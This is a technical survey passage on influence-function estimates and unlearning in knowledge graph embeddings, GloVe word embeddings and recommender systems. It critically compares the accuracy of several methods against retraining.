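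### Failures in knowledge graph embeddings

CRIAGE failed on ConvE in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues because the object's Hessian block had no inverse. Whether damping would give a good estimate depends on why the loss is flat in some direction. With logistic loss, any fact whose gradient has a component in a direction also adds curvature there. If none of the encoded subject–relation pairs has a component in the flat direction, no fact's gradient does either, and damping doesn't harm the estimate.

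The other possibility is that the scores are so extreme that the curvature is lost to rounding. A score of 20 gives a probability of 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed gradient and curvature are both zero. With damping, the fact's estimated influence is then zero even though its real effect is unknown, which makes both the size of the estimate and the ranking unreliable.

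Softmax training could lead to such scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derived CRIAGE for logistic loss, where *p* is the sigmoid of a fact's own score. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their main models with softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between scores. Take the earlier scores of 4 for Portugal, 2 for Brazil and −1.5 for Norway:

| Change to all three scores | Softmax pull on Portugal | Pull in CRIAGE's formula |
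|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Subtract 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Add 16 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The softmax loss is the same for all three versions, but CRIAGE's formula gives the fact a different influence in each. Regularisation limits how far the scores can drift, but their level can still differ between subject–relation pairs. The mismatch therefore affects the ranking of the influence estimates as well as their sizes.

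With softmax loss, the gradient and curvature for the object's vector are still −(1 − *p*)*a* and *p*(1 − *p*)*aa*ᵀ, with *p* now the softmax probability. The derivation would therefore work for softmax training if this *p* were used in both expressions and in the Hessian block.

But the loss mismatch was not CRIAGE's main problem. When Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult with the loss CRIAGE is designed for, CRIAGE's deletions did only slightly more damage on WN18RR and no more on FB15k-237.

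A more important cause on WN18RR may be that CRIAGE covers only facts with the same object as the target. Many WN18RR predictions depend on a reverse fact, which CRIAGE's published rule excludes because it has a different object. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they gave every method the same list of neighbours, but it is unclear how CRIAGE's formula treated those with a different object.

Freezing the other embeddings also makes the estimated sizes of influence wrong for facts that CRIAGE covers. It seems to harm their ranking less, which agreed closely with retraining on Nations and Kinship. For facts that act only through another entity, freezing makes both the sizes and the ranking wrong, and calculating more accurately within the block can't fix this.

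### Following the training run

Some newer methods avoid most of these problems by differentiating the training run itself. *MAGIC* gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates exactly how the finished model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. For plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of αₜ and a batch *B*ₜ at step *t*, the estimate for fact *x* and target *z* is

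$$I(x,z)\;\approx\;-\sum_{t\,:\,x\in B_t}\alpha_t\left(\frac{\partial \psi(z)}{\partial \theta_{t+1}}\right)^{\top}\nabla L(x,\theta_t)$$

The left factor in each product is the slope of the final score with respect to the parameters just after step *t*, including their effect through all later steps. Gradient Rollback in effect uses the slope at the end of training for every step. *MAGIC* computes the correct slopes by working backwards from the finished model, reloading or recomputing the parameters at each step. It needs no inverse Hessian or damping and doesn't assume that training has converged.

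*MAGIC* tested its predictions by dropping a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same random choices and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average Spearman correlation was 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. *MAGIC* also predicted the sizes of the changes in loss well. These tests removed hundreds of examples at a time, so they don't measure how well the method ranks single examples.

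Explaining one prediction takes about three to five times as long as training the model. On FB15k-237, where one training run takes 15 minutes, that would be 45 to 75 minutes, compared with 19 hours to retrain once for each of 75 neighbours. The explanation would cover all 272,115 training facts, including distant ones such as Rui's birthplace. But each prediction needs its own backward pass, so explaining 100 predictions would take three to five days.

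*MAGIC* tested its method on image and language models, not knowledge graph embeddings, and there are reasons to expect more difficulty with a sparse graph. The estimate is still a straight-line extrapolation from a small change in a fact's weight. In the one-parameter model with two facts, trained to convergence, it would give −1/9 instead of −1/6, as the influence function does. Accuracy also fell in those experiments when the researchers dropped as much as 20% of the data. As with influence functions, the estimate for several facts is the sum of their individual estimates, so it can't represent joint effects.

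The method also requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change in a weight has a proportionally larger effect. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth. The suggested workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then leaves out what the model learned in those steps. With batches of 1,000 facts, one pass over FB15k-237 takes 273 steps, so the estimates could leave out the entire first pass.

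### Deleting facts from a trained model

An accurate influence estimate would also let us delete a fact from a trained model by subtracting its effect. Approximate unlearning deletes data without full retraining, whereas exact unlearning retrains the model on the remaining data. *Unlearning of Knowledge Graph Embedding via Preference Optimization* (Liu, Ke et al., 2025) proposes an approximate method, GraphDPO, and applies it to TransE.

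GraphDPO deletes facts by training the model to prefer replacements, without estimating influence. For each fact, it picks a replacement answer at random from entities that have no direct link to the old answer. To delete (Bruce Wayne, friend, James Gordon), for example, it might use (Bruce Wayne, friend, Tony Stark). The training uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models. To protect the rest of the graph, GraphDPO also retrains on facts near the deleted ones and penalises changes to the embeddings of neighbouring entities.

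Liu and colleagues built eight tests from four knowledge graphs by deleting 10% or 20% of the facts, far more than leave-one-out removes. They report gains of up to 10.1% over other approximate methods on one of their MRR-based measures.

GraphDPO also has a different goal from matching a retrained model. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure if the model can still infer a deleted fact from the remaining ones, but retraining would often have that result. Suppose Ana gives up her Portuguese citizenship and an editor deletes (Ana, nationality, Portugal). A retrained model may well predict it again from her birthplace. GraphDPO tries to prevent this so that the outdated fact is gone. But if the aim is to find out what the original prediction depended on, the retrained model's answer is the correct one, because it shows that the model did not need the deleted fact.

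## Does the approach work for word embeddings and recommender systems?

The approach has worked well in tests on simple models. In GloVe word embeddings and basic recommenders, estimates that let only one or two vectors change have correlated with the results of retraining at 0.98 or higher. However, the GloVe tests removed documents only in sets, never individually. Agreement also drops when a recommender includes a neural network that all users share.

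### Tracing bias in GloVe

GloVe learns from a table of counts, where *X*ᵢⱼ is a weighted count of how often word *j* appears near word *i*. Each word has a vector *w*, a second vector *u* for its role as a neighbour, and two offsets, *b* and *c*. Training minimises

$$J=\sum_i\sum_j f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i^{\top}u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

The dot product plus the offsets should therefore match the logarithm of the count. The weight *f* grows with the count and reaches its maximum of 1 at a count of 100.

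Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked which documents give a word embedding its gender bias. Their larger corpus had 1.4 million *New York Times* articles and a vocabulary of 213,687 words. With 200 numbers per vector, the model has about 86 million parameters, and even LiSSA was too slow to run for every article.

They therefore hold the context vectors *u* and all the offsets fixed. Each *w*ᵢ then appears only in its own row of the loss, so the Hessian splits into a separate 200 × 200 block for each word:

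$$H_i=\sum_j 2f(X_{ij})\,u_ju_j^{\top}$$

To estimate the effect of removing an article, they subtract its counts from the table to get a new table *X̃*. They then calculate how this changes the gradient *g*ᵢ for each relevant word and move the word's vector accordingly:

$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\big[g_i(\tilde X)-g_i(X)\big]$$

With everything else fixed, fitting *w*ᵢ is a weighted linear regression, so the only error inside the block comes from using the old counts in *H*ᵢ. Suppose a word's vector is a single number, its only context word has the vector 1, and the offsets are zero. The word's vector then equals the logarithm of the count. If removing an article lowers the count from 20 to 19, the estimate is 96% of the true change, but if the count falls from 20 to 10, it is only 59%. If the count falls from 200 to 150, the estimate is exact because both counts have full weight.

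The bias measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares two sets of target words, such as science words *S* and arts words *T*, by their similarity to male words *A* and female words *B*:

$$g(c)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\cos(w_c,w_a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\cos(w_c,w_b)$$

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{mean}_{s\in S}\,g(s)-\text{mean}_{t\in T}\,g(t)}{\text{standard deviation of } g \text{ over } S\cup T}$$

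Suppose two science words have *g* values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The means differ by 0.12. Dividing that by the standard deviation of all four values, 0.073, gives a bias of 1.64 towards linking science with men. The real test has eight words in each of the four sets, so the program has to update at most 32 vectors per article. Cosines can also be compared between separately trained embeddings.

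### Checking the GloVe estimates

Brunet and colleagues also used a smaller corpus of 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, and a second bias test that compares musical instruments and weapons by their similarity to pleasant and unpleasant words. For each corpus and test, they took the articles estimated to raise or lower bias the most and removed them in sets of 10 to 1,000 (Wikipedia) or 100 to 10,000 (*New York Times*). They retrained the embeddings five times without each set, using different seeds, and compared the average bias with the predicted bias.

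| Corpus | Bias test | Bias before removal (± standard deviation across seeds) | *r*² between predicted and retrained bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | science and arts | 0.957 ± 0.150 | 0.986 |
| Wikipedia | instruments and weapons | 0.108 ± 0.213 | 0.993 |
| *New York Times* | science and arts | 1.14 ± 0.124 | 0.995 |
| *New York Times* | instruments and weapons | 1.32 ± 0.056 | 0.997 |

These correlations are very high, but each is based on only ten sets, half chosen to raise the bias and half to lower it. Estimates with the right directions and roughly the right order of sizes would be enough to produce a strong correlation. When removing a set reversed the bias, the estimates were too small, but their order was still correct.

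The comparison with random removal is more convincing, because 38 of the 40 targeted sets changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of the 36 random sets. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles with the largest estimated contributions cut the science–arts bias by 40%, while removing ten chosen using word-association counts cut it by 4%. In the *New York Times*, removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the bias.

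*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) takes this agreement as strong evidence that the estimates are a trustworthy substitute for retraining. That is fair for sets of articles, but nobody checked the estimate for any individual article. The *New York Times* article with the largest estimated effect, which is about hormone therapy, should shift the bias by about 0.5%, or 0.006. Seed noise is about 20 times larger, so by the formula in the section on seed noise, detecting this effect would take about 3,500 training runs with the article and 3,500 without it.

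Removing the 10,000 articles estimated to contribute most to the bias in GloVe also lowered the bias in word2vec, another word embedding model, from 1.35 to 0.11. The estimates therefore reflected properties of the corpus as well as of the trained GloVe model.

Many of the most influential articles mentioned "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. Brunet and colleagues found that removing articles moved rarer words more. A few articles can therefore change the measured bias a lot by moving one or two rare words. The old counts in *H*ᵢ also cause the largest error for these words.

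### Tracing bias in a knowledge graph

Du and colleagues used a similar restriction for gender bias in TransE, where each entity's block of the Hessian is a single number times the identity matrix. On average, that number is

$$\alpha_e=N_e-\frac{2|G|}{|E|}$$

*N*ₑ is the number of training facts that mention entity *e*, |*G*| is the number of facts in the graph and |*E*| is the number of entities. The subtracted term is the average number of facts per entity. An entity with fewer facts than average therefore has negative curvature until damping raises it, and its estimated influence depends heavily on the damping constant. Du and colleagues expect this to matter less for the people in their study because, they say, most appear in hundreds or thousands of facts. They also use these counts to justify ignoring interactions between entities, since two particular entities usually appear together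 only once.

Tracing bias to individual facts is useful because the numbers of men and women in an occupation don't fully determine the bias. The graph had 1,342 male animators and 235 female ones, yet the model's errors were smaller for the women. For actors, the estimated influence of a single fact was at most about 0.00001, compared with a total bias of −0.077.

An effect that small would be very hard to verify by retraining, so Du and colleagues removed hundreds or thousands of facts at a time. They fixed the seeds and trained on a single processor thread to keep randomness from varying between runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen facts hardly changed the bias, so the method did find facts that affected it, even though the predicted changes for mathematicians were several times too large.

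Some of that excess may come from how they chose the facts. If the estimates contain random errors, the facts with the highest estimates will tend to be those whose influence the method overestimated, so adding up thousands of these estimates exaggerates the total. Brunet and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each article's estimate over ten embeddings.

Du and colleagues also estimated how much harder it would be to predict a person's occupation if the graph recorded a different gender for them. They compared these estimates with US census data rather than with the results of retraining. The average estimate for each occupation had a correlation of 0.61 with the proportion of men in that occupation. This supports the estimates as a measure of bias, but it doesn't test whether the influence function correctly predicted the effect of changing the recorded gender.

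### Two vectors in a recommender

Matrix factorisation, a standard recommender model, predicts a user's rating of an item as the dot product of a user vector *p* and an item vector *q*. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Interpretability into Latent Factor Models via Fast Influence Analysis*, explain a predicted rating by letting only those two vectors move. CRIAGE, by comparison, lets only the object's vector move. For user *u*, item *i* and a past rating *z*, the estimated influence is

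$$I(z)\approx-\nabla \hat y_{ui}^{\top}\,H_{ui}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted rating, and *H*ᵤᵢ covers only the two vectors and the training ratings that involve the user or the item.

The two vectors don't interact in this calculation. Ana's ratings of other films affect only her vector, and other users' ratings of the target film affect only the film's vector. The one rating that would affect both is Ana's rating of the target film, which the model predicts. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2018), uses squared-error loss, so fitting each vector is a linear regression. The loss then can't have negative curvature, and the only errors come from the frozen vectors and the removed rating's own curvature.

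The error from the removed rating's curvature shrinks as a user rates more films, as in the one-parameter model. If every film vector is the single number 1 and there is no regularisation, the estimate is 67% of the true influence for a user with three ratings and 96% for a user with 28.

Cheng and colleagues tested business ratings from Yelp, with about 28 per user, and film ratings from MovieLens 1M, with about 166 per user. They picked 100 test ratings from each dataset, found the past rating with the largest estimated influence on each prediction, and retrained the model several times without it. The Pearson correlation between estimated and average actual influence was 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on MovieLens.

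This was a real leave-one-out test, which neither bias study could do, but it was fairly lenient. It included only the top-ranked rating for each prediction, so it doesn't show whether a different rating mattered more. Influences can be positive or negative, and getting the signs right is enough to produce a high correlation. If half the influences were negative and their sizes were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, estimates with the right signs but unrelated sizes would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the true influences.

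The restricted method took at most five seconds per prediction in every setting. The ordinary influence function, which Cheng and colleagues computed with conjugate gradients, took 3 to 40 minutes. For matrix factorisation, the restricted method was 135 to 2,411 times faster.

In one example, the model predicted that a user with 53 past ratings would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars. The most influential past rating was a 3 for *A Close Shave*, with an influence of −0.036. The explanation lists six ratings whose influences add up to −0.077, so removing all six would raise the prediction only to about 4.12. Cheng and colleagues suggest telling the user that the prediction is "mostly because of" these six ratings, which overstates their effect even if they are the most influential.

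### When all users share a network

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) replaces the dot product with a neural network that takes the user's and item's vectors as input. Every rating helps train the network, much as every fact helps train ConvE's filters. Cheng and colleagues ignore changes to the network's weights because one rating is a tiny part of the whole dataset but a larger part of the few hundred ratings used to train a pair of vectors. The correlations were lower than for matrix factorisation, at 0.92 on Yelp and 0.84 on MovieLens.

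*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, which uses influence estimates to look for the smallest set of a user's past ratings whose removal would replace the top recommendation with a particular alternative. In one example, removing a user's ratings of *Contact* and *Fargo* would have changed the recommendation from *The Silence of the Lambs* to *Donnie Brasco*. ACCENT estimates each rating's influence on the gap between the two films' scores, then adds ratings to the set, starting with the most influential, until their combined estimated influence exceeds the gap.

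Tran and colleagues retrained the models for 452 MovieLens users. With NCF, the predicted replacement ranked first for about 57% of users. Estimated and actual influence had a correlation of 0.77, but the typical error was 0.36, slightly more than the standard deviation of the true influences (0.34). The estimates therefore ordered the effects fairly well but were slightly less accurate than predicting the average influence every time. Tran and colleagues attribute the errors to the assumption that only the user's and item's embeddings change. They also found that ACCENT sometimes overestimated a set's total influence and so stopped too early.

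The results were better for a second model, which also uses known relations between films. The typical error was 1.17 against a standard deviation of about 3.7, and 82% of the replacements happened. Choosing which ratings to remove by the model's attention weights, which need no influence function, succeeded in 77% of cases and took more removals, 3.6 on average compared with 2.8. Gradient Rollback, which keeps records during training, also had only moderate success on MovieLens in the tests described earlier. ACCENT remains in use, for example as the main method in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025).

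### Larger deletions and graph networks

Recent work on recommenders mostly uses influence functions for unlearning, where many ratings have to go at once. Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, gave 20% of users fake interactions with items they were unlikely to want, trained on everything, and then tried to remove the effect of the fake data. One of the methods they tested, IFRU, is based on influence functions. The table shows its results for matrix factorisation, measured by the share of relevant items that appear in the top 20 recommendations:

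| Dataset | With fake data | Retrained without it | After IFRU | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.1795 | 0.1888 | 0.1803 | 9% |
| Amazon | 0.0169 | 0.0214 | 0.0176 | 16% |
| Yelp | 0.0231 | 0.0310 | 0.0233 | 3% |

IFRU was fast, taking 34 seconds on MovieLens compared with 975 for retraining, but it recovered little of the lost accuracy. The size of the deletion is probably one reason. Another may be the loss function, which compares an item the user chose with one the user didn't, so each term depends on three vectors. Recommendation accuracy is also only an indirect measure of whether the vectors match those of a retrained model.

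Prakash and colleagues' method, Obliviate, approximates the curvature with statistics from the Adam optimiser and then fine-tunes the result. It closed about 30% of the gap on MovieLens and Yelp and overshot on Amazon. The theorem behind its first stage has a sign error. It subtracts *H*⁻¹*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the deleted data's loss, but the proof shows that this term should be added. Following the theorem would make the model fit the deleted data better. The code probably uses the right sign, because the first stage alone slightly improved the recommendations.

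Other unlearning methods differ in how much of the model the estimate covers. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) limits the update to the neighbourhood of the deleted interactions. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information* (2025) uses influence functions to remove whole entities and relations by deleting all their triples. Removing an average relation from FB15k-237 deletes about 1,150 triples at once, which is much larger than the small change the formula assumes.

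Graph neural networks add a further difficulty. They calculate each node's vector from its neighbours' vectors, so deleting a link changes the prediction even before retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, tested an older influence function that ignores this effect. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, its estimates for two measures of how information spreads through the network had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 with the results of retraining.

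The new method adds the immediate effect, which was about as large as the effect of retraining and nearly unrelated to it. Its estimates reached correlations of up to 0.95 with a version of the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model close to its trained weights, so this result doesn't show that the method predicts ordinary retraining. The immediate effect doesn't arise in DistMult, ComplEx and TransE, because they store each entity's vector instead of calculating it from the graph.

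### Why the restriction works better in some models

| Model | Data behind each embedding | What researchers removed | Outcome | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | at least 15 occurrences per word | 10 to 10,000 documents | bias over 32 or 100 words | 0.99 or more |
| TransE | often hundreds of facts per person | 500 to 5,000 facts | average over an occupation | above 0.95 |
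| Matrix factorisation | about 28 (Yelp) or 166 (MovieLens) ratings per user | one rating | one predicted rating | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| NCF, Cheng and colleagues | the same | one rating | one predicted rating | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| NCF, Tran and colleagues | about 135 ratings per user | about five ratings | gap between two films | 0.77 |

Comparing matrix factorisation with NCF gives the clearest evidence that a separable loss matters. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on the same datasets for both, and the correlation was lower each time for NCF, which uses a shared network. GloVe's loss separates by word once the context vectors are fixed. In a knowledge graph, facts link entities directly to one another, and an entity can be the subject of some facts and the object of others, so freezing its neighbours leaves out more than fixing the context vectors does in GloVe.

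The number of observations per embedding should matter too, but these results don't show it clearly. Yelp has far fewer ratings per user than MovieLens, yet its correlations were higher. Its largest influences were also bigger, which makes them easier to distinguish from seed noise. The charts for matrix factorisation extend to 0.6 stars in either direction on Yelp and 0.2 on MovieLens. A Pearson correlation also would not be affected if the estimates were all too small by the same factor. With 16 numbers per vector and little regularisation, an average Yelp rating could supply up to 57% of the curvature in its own direction. At 57%, the plain estimate would be less than half the Newton estimate.

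Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the estimate for each of 1,000 documents has a random error as large as the document's true effect. Each estimate is nearly useless, but if all the effects point the same way, their total will typically be off by only about 3%. A bias measured over many words or people can therefore be a good target for influence functions even when a single prediction is not. Averaging doesn't help explain why a model thinks Ana is Portuguese, because that depends on the estimates for a few individual facts. It also doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, such as those from leaving out the curvature correction.
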